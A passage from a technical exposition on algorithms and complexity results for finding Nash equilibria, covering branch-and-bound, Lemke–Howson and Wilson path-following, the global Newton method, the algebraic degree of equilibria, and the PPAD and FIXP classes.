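Dividing the space of strategies into boxes avoids complex solutions and invalid probabilities. For each box, the program calculates how much each polynomial can differ from its value at one corner. If some polynomial cannot reach zero, the box contains no solution. Otherwise, the program tries Newton's method. If it finds a solution and can prove that the box contains no other, it has finished with that box. If not, it divides the box further.

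For example, suppose we divide the cube of strategy profiles into eight equal boxes in the game with c = 3/16. In two of them, x₂ and x₃ are both at least 1/2, so x₂x₃ is at least 1/4 and cannot equal 3/16. We can discard both boxes without solving the equations.

The weakness of this method is the number of boxes. Halving a box in every direction produces 2ᴰ smaller ones, which is 8 for format (2,2,2), 64 for (3,3,3) and 4,096 for (5,5,5). Datta therefore expected homotopy continuation to handle much larger games.

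Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2026), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, use a more selective search. They give each player i an unknown payoff level vᵢ that is at least as high as the payoff uᵢⱼ of every pure strategy j. If xᵢⱼ is the probability that player i plays strategy j, then at an equilibrium the product xᵢⱼ(vᵢ − uᵢⱼ) is zero for every strategy. They search for the profile that makes the largest of these products as small as possible. Nash's theorem guarantees that the minimum is zero.

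The program divides the space into regions and, within each, replaces products of unknowns with linear bounds, which are tighter in smaller regions. For instance, if q and r both lie between 0 and 1/2, then qr is at least (q + r)/2 − 1/4 and at most q/2. Linear problems are easy to solve, so the program can quickly find a lower bound on the largest product in that region. If this bound is higher than the best result so far, the program discards the region.

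If the search stops early, its result still limits how much any player can gain by switching. For example, if the largest product is 0.001 and no player has more than five strategies, no player can gain more than 0.005. In tests reported by Černý and colleagues, the program substantially outperformed earlier methods that are guaranteed to find an equilibrium given enough time. The program stops once it finds one equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether the game has others.

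## Finding one equilibrium

A search for one equilibrium can stop at the first it finds, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. The simplest approach is to check the pure profiles, then the other combinations of supports from smallest to largest. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham proposed a method of this kind in 2008. It is fast when some equilibrium uses few strategies. If the only equilibrium is totally mixed, the search must try every other combination of supports first and then solve the full system of indifference equations.

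Path-following methods avoid most of this work. They start from an altered game whose equilibrium is obvious, then trace a single curve of real strategy profiles to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Two players

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published the first such method in 1964, for two players. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains it with the following game, in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column.

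| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

We pick any of player 1's strategies, such as middle, and add a large bonus to player 1's payoff for using it. Player 1 then always plays middle, and player 2's best reply is right. This is the only equilibrium of the altered game. As we reduce the bonus to zero, we adjust the players' strategies so they remain in equilibrium. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) describes the algorithm this way.

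The table shows the whole path. Player 1's mixtures list the probabilities of top, middle and bottom.

| What changes | Player 1's mixture | Probability of left | Bonus for middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus falls | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | large to 1 |
| Player 1 shifts from middle to bottom | (0, 1, 0) to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 shifts towards left | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 0 to 1/3 | 1 to 0 |
| Player 2 shifts further | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 to −1/2 |
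| Player 1 brings in top and drops bottom | (0, 3/5, 2/5) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Player 2 shifts further | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/2 to 1 | −1/2 to 1 |
| Player 1 drops middle | (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The bonus falls | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 to minus infinity |

Middle earns 5 plus the bonus against right, and bottom earns 6, so the two are equally good when the bonus reaches 1. Player 1 can then move probability from middle to bottom. Player 2 becomes indifferent at (0, 3/5, 2/5) and starts to use left. This makes bottom less attractive, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep player 1 indifferent. The bonus reaches 0 when left has probability 1/3, and the players are then at an equilibrium of the original game.

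The Lemke–Howson algorithm stops there, after three steps. If we let the bonus become negative, the path continues and meets the game's other two equilibria. In the first, the row player mixes with probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the column player plays left with probability 2/3. The second is the pure profile (top, left).

In a generic game, the path cannot return to an earlier corner, because there are exactly two ways to leave each corner and returning would require a third. When the bonus first reaches 1, for example, we can go back by raising the bonus or go forward by bringing in bottom. The path cannot return to large positive bonuses either, because the altered game has only one equilibrium there and the path started from it. There are only finitely many corners, so the bonus must eventually reach zero.

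A bonus for a different strategy can lead to a different equilibrium. For example, if player 1 gets the bonus for using top, the path goes straight to (top, left). But this method may not reach every equilibrium. Von Stengel describes a game by Robert Wilson with three strategies per player and three equilibria, in which all six possible bonuses lead to the same equilibrium.

Each step requires only linear algebra. But according to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), Rahul Savani and von Stengel showed that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

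### More than two players

With three or more players, parts of the path are curved, because the indifference equations contain products of unknowns. The three-player game by Orzech and Rinard whose equilibrium involves √13 gives a short example. The players' first strategies earn more than their second by

2x₂ − x₂x₃ − 1 for player 1,

x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1 for player 2,

3x₁x₂ − 1 for player 3.

We add a bonus b to player 3's payoff for using the first strategy. If b is greater than 1, player 3 always uses that strategy, so x₃ = 1. Player 2's difference is then −1, so x₂ = 0, and player 1's difference is also −1, so x₁ = 0. The path from there has four parts.

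| What changes | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus falls | 0 | 0 | 1 | large to 1 |
| Player 3 brings in the second strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1/2 | 1 |
| Player 2 brings in the first strategy | 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three players mix | 0 to 0.57 | 2/3 to 0.59 | 1/2 to 0.30 | 1 to 0 |

In the last part, players 1 and 2 are indifferent when

x₂ = 1/(2 − x₃) and x₁ = (1 − 2x₃)/(1 − x₃).

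Player 3 is indifferent without a bonus when 3x₁x₂ = 1, which gives the same quadratic as before, x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0. Every point on the path is an equilibrium of some altered game, so x₃ is always a probability there, and the path cannot lead to the negative root, about −3.30. It leads only to the other root.

In 1971, Wilson extended Lemke and Howson's method to any number of players by adding the players one at a time. In the example, his method would first fix player 3's strategy and find an equilibrium between players 1 and 2. It would then let player 3 mix and follow a curve from that equilibrium, one of the curves Wilson used to prove that the number of equilibria is odd. The curve may lead to a different equilibrium of the smaller game instead of to one of the full game. If it does, the method follows a path within the smaller game to another of its equilibria and tries again from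 there.

*A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) fills in steps that Wilson left undefined and gives the first implementation of his method. Each part of the path is a curve defined by one fewer equation than there are unknowns. To find where the curve ends, the program adds an equation requiring either that a strategy in use has probability zero or that an unused strategy is a best reply. It solves the resulting system exactly with a Gröbner basis and checks whether any solution satisfies the inequalities. If none does, it tries another equation, and in a generic game exactly one of them works.

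In a degenerate game, several choices may work at once, and an arbitrary choice could make the program loop. The program therefore keeps a list of the alternatives and goes back to them if necessary. If a system has infinitely many solutions, Fargier and colleagues suggest changing the payoffs slightly at random, which gives an approximate equilibrium.

They compared the program with a search through supports of increasing size, on games with three to seven players and two to four strategies each. They first set aside the games with a pure equilibrium, which left 10 to 40 of every 100. The search through supports was faster for games with up to six players and two strategies each. Path-following was faster when each player had at least three strategies, because there are then many more supports. With seven players and two strategies each, the two methods performed about equally.

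### The global Newton method

*A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003) follows the path numerically and includes all the players from the start. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) explains how this works. The method gives every strategy of every player its own random bonus. If the bonuses are large enough, each player uses the strategy with the largest bonus, whatever the others do. The program multiplies all the bonuses by a number λ and follows the equilibrium from λ = 1 to λ = 0. With two players and a bonus for only one strategy, the method takes the same steps as Lemke and Howson's algorithm.

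The homotopy methods in the previous section move steadily from the starting system to the target, and they use complex numbers to avoid points where solutions merge. The global Newton method uses only real numbers and allows λ to change direction. For example, in the family of games with cost c, the totally mixed equilibria satisfy x₁² − x₁ + c = 0. If we start at x₁ = 1/4 and c = 3/16 and keep increasing x₁, c rises to 1/4, where the two equilibria merge, and then falls back to 3/16 at x₁ = 3/4. A program that treats c as one more unknown can follow this curve through the turning point.

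Because the path can turn back, it may cross λ = 0 several times, and each crossing is an equilibrium. The path ends at large negative values of λ, so a complete run finds an odd number of equilibria, though not necessarily all of them.

The program follows a mostly curved path in small straight steps, so errors build up. Every few steps, it uses Newton's method to return to the path. If this does not work well enough, it changes the bonuses so that the current profile becomes an exact equilibrium of the altered game. This removes the error but also the guarantee that the path leads to an equilibrium, and Blum and colleagues report that the program occasionally gets stuck in a loop. They then restart it with new random bonuses or take smaller steps. There is no known limit on how many steps a run may need.

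A better starting point can shorten the path. Near a given profile, we can approximate the game by one in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. The equations of this simpler game are linear, so an extension of Lemke and Howson's algorithm can solve it. Repeating this process usually leads quickly to a profile close to an equilibrium, but it does not always converge. The global Newton method can start from this profile.

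Gambit includes the method under the name gnm, using code written by Blum and Shelton.

### Equilibria that no formula can express

A path-following program usually returns decimal approximations. With two players, we can always find an exact equilibrium if the payoffs are rational numbers. The equations for any combination of supports are then linear with rational coefficients, so for every equilibrium there is one with the same supports and rational probabilities.

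This fails with three players, as Nash's poker example showed. For format (2,2,2), however, the equations reduce to a quadratic, so every game with integer payoffs has an equilibrium in which each probability has the form a + b√c, with a, b and c rational, as Orzech and Rinard prove. Three-player games with more strategies can produce much more complicated numbers. In 1979 V. Bubelis showed that every real algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients) is a player's equilibrium payoff in some three-player game with integer payoffs.

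Orzech and Rinard's four-player game from 2025 has only one equilibrium. Although every payoff is 0, 1 or 2, that equilibrium cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots of any order. The polynomial of degree 6 given earlier for x₁ does not factor over the rational numbers, so x₁ is not a root of any polynomial of lower degree with rational coefficients.

A number of high degree can still have a formula. For example, the sixth root of 2 also has degree 6. Whether one exists depends on the polynomial's Galois group, which consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every polynomial equation with rational coefficients among them. For x₃² + 3x₃ − 1, we can swap the two roots or leave them in place, so the group has two elements. In the four-player game, all 720 rearrangements of the six roots belong to the group. Évariste Galois proved that a formula using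 arithmetic and roots exists only if the group is solvable, which means that it can be broken down into commutative groups. The group of all rearrangements of five or more objects is not solvable, so the six roots have no such formula.

Orzech and Rinard also give a five-player game with probabilities of degree 26. For larger numbers of players, they put copies of these two games side by side. If copies alone cannot give the required number of players, they add two players who force each other to copy another player's mixture. The degree therefore stays at 6 or 26 however many players there are, while the number of candidates in a generic game grows like n!/e.

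### One equilibrium can be as complex as the whole count

In 2026 Orzech and Rinard closed this gap with the theorem described earlier, whose proof they found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. For every n ≥ 4, some n-player game with two strategies per player has a single equilibrium, and its probabilities have algebraic degree !n. These probabilities cannot be written in radicals, because the Galois group contains all permutations of the !n roots.

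In the proof, we first treat the payoffs as symbols. When we take the payoffs around a loop of complex values, as in the monodromy method, the !n candidates may change places. By a theorem of Alexander Esterov, suitable loops can produce every rearrangement of the candidates, so they all have different values of x₁. If two had the same value, a loop could take that pair to any other pair, so all the candidates would have the same x₁. By symmetry between the players, they would also agree in every other coordinate, leaving only one candidate. The polynomial for x₁ therefore has !n different roots. It also cannot factor, because loops can take any root to any other, but a root of one factor always remains a root of that factor.

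The next step is to find a game with a single equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs. In Orzech and Rinard's "anchor" game, each player from 1 to n − 1 wants to match the next player, and player n wants to do the opposite of player 1. The payoff differences are 2x₂ − 1, 2x₃ − 1, ..., 2xₙ − 1 and 1 − 2x₁.

If player 2 uses the first strategy more than half the time, player 1 always uses the first strategy, so player n always uses the second. Player n − 1 matches player n, and so on down to player 2, who must then always use the second strategy. This contradicts the assumption about player 2. The same argument works for every other player and for probabilities below 1/2, so in the only equilibrium every player uses each strategy half the time.

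The Jacobian determinant at the even mixture is not zero, so a small enough change in the payoffs moves this equilibrium only slightly and creates no second equilibrium near it. None can appear farther away either. If games arbitrarily close to the anchor game had such equilibria, these would approach another equilibrium of the anchor game, but the even mixture is its only one.

The remaining step is to replace the symbols with rational payoffs close to those of the anchor game. Some choices would make the polynomial factor. For example, t² − c does not factor while c is a symbol, but it does at c = 9/4, where its roots are 3/2 and −3/2. Such exceptions are rare among rational numbers, and every interval contains rational numbers that are not squares of rational numbers. Hilbert's irreducibility theorem extends this to the polynomials of the game, so some rational payoffs near the anchor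 keep the degree at !n and the Galois group at its full size. Multiplying the payoffs by a common denominator makes them integers without changing the equilibrium.

A single equilibrium can therefore be as algebraically complex as the full set of candidates. Any polynomial with rational coefficients that has the equilibrium's x₁ value as a root also has every other candidate's x₁ value as a root, even though no other candidate is an equilibrium. With ten players, the lowest-degree such polynomial has degree 1,334,961 and no zero coefficients, while the game's table has only 10,240 payoffs.

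Orzech and Rinard argue that this makes the equilibrium hard to play. A player must randomise with exactly the right probability, and they suggest that this requires storing and evaluating the huge polynomial. The polynomial may not be necessary, though, because Newton's method can calculate as many digits of the equilibrium as we like from the original ten equations, given a good enough starting point.

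### Two kinds of approximate equilibrium

If we cannot write an equilibrium exactly, we have to approximate it. The usual choice is an ε-equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Blum and colleagues point out that an ε-equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium.

The game with cost c = 0.2501 is an example. When everyone mixes evenly, players 2 and 3 are indifferent, and player 1 can gain only 0.00005 by switching to the second strategy, so the even mixture is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.00005. But the game has no totally mixed equilibrium, because c is above 1/4. In every exact equilibrium, player 1 uses only one strategy, so x₁ is 0 or 1, which differs by 1/2 from its value in the even mixture.

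If we want a profile that players have little reason to abandon, it may be enough that no player can gain much by switching strategies. If we want to know how people would behave in an exact equilibrium, we need a profile close to one. Etessami and Yannakakis (2007), in *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points*, call this second kind of profile a strong approximation. The problems of finding the two kinds belong to different complexity classes, which are groups of problems of similar difficulty.

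### How hard it is to find one equilibrium

The class PPAD contains the problems that we can solve by following a path to its end. The path runs through a network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. We can quickly calculate where the links at any point lead, but the network has far too many points to list. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. There must be one, because every path with a beginning also has an end, but the path may be exponentially long. Lemke and Howson's algorithm follows a path of this kind.

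A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PPAD. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) reports that Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four or more players. Two groups independently extended the result to three players, and the paper proves it for two. With three or more players, these results concern ε-equilibria with exponentially small ε, because exact equilibria may involve irrational probabilities.

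By this measure, a game with many players is no harder than a two-player game, relative to the size of its payoff table. The number of candidates does not matter, because an ε-equilibrium need not be near any of them. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which is still an open question.

Allowing larger gains from switching strategies does not always make an equilibrium easier to find. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) considers games with so many players that the full payoff table would be too long, so a short program calculates the payoffs instead. For some constant ε, finding a profile in which every strategy in use is within ε of the best is as hard as any problem in PPAD. All the hard games in the proof have pure equilibria, but finding one means searching exponentially many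 profiles.

The class FIXP covers the harder task of finding an exact equilibrium, or a profile close to one, with three or more players. It contains problems of finding a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic and maxima, such as the map in Nash's 1951 proof. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, explains that finding an equilibrium is complete for FIXP with three or more players and complete for PPAD with two. The difference comes from the products of unknowns in the equations. If the function uses only linear operations, FIXP reduces to PPAD.

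*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) illustrates the difficulty with the square-root-sum problem, which asks which of two sums of square roots is larger. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. Longer sums can agree to many more digits, and it is hard to tell in advance how many digits we need to compare them. A fast method for finding a profile near an exact equilibrium would also solve the square-root-sum problem quickly.

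The existential theory of the reals covers questions about whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Every finite game has an equilibrium, but we can ask whether it has one in a particular region, for instance one in which no probability is above 1/2. Schaefer and Štefankovič, in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, prove that questions about equilibria can be as hard as any question in this class. A computer can answer all such questions with a moderate amount of memory, but it may need a very long time.

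### A second equilibrium or the best one

Finding another equilibrium can be harder than finding the first, even with two players. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, so a fast method for this would also give a fast way to solve every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. According to Abo and colleagues, it is similarly hard to find an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or one that uses a given strategy.

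Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium remains NP-hard even when every player has two strategies and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of at most four others. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game, with players representing the variables. The game always has one trivial equilibrium, and it has others only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

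In a generic two-player game, a third equilibrium is in one respect easier to find than a second. If we know two equilibria, there must be a third, because the number of equilibria is odd, but if we know only one, there may be no other. We can reach a third by following paths of the Lemke-Howson type from the equilibria we already know, though the path may be long.

Finding a specific equilibrium is also harder than finding an arbitrary one. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* proves that finding any of the equilibria that Lemke and Howson's algorithm would reach is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including all the problems in NP. So a faster method for finding some equilibrium might not find one that Lemke and Howson's algorithm would reach.
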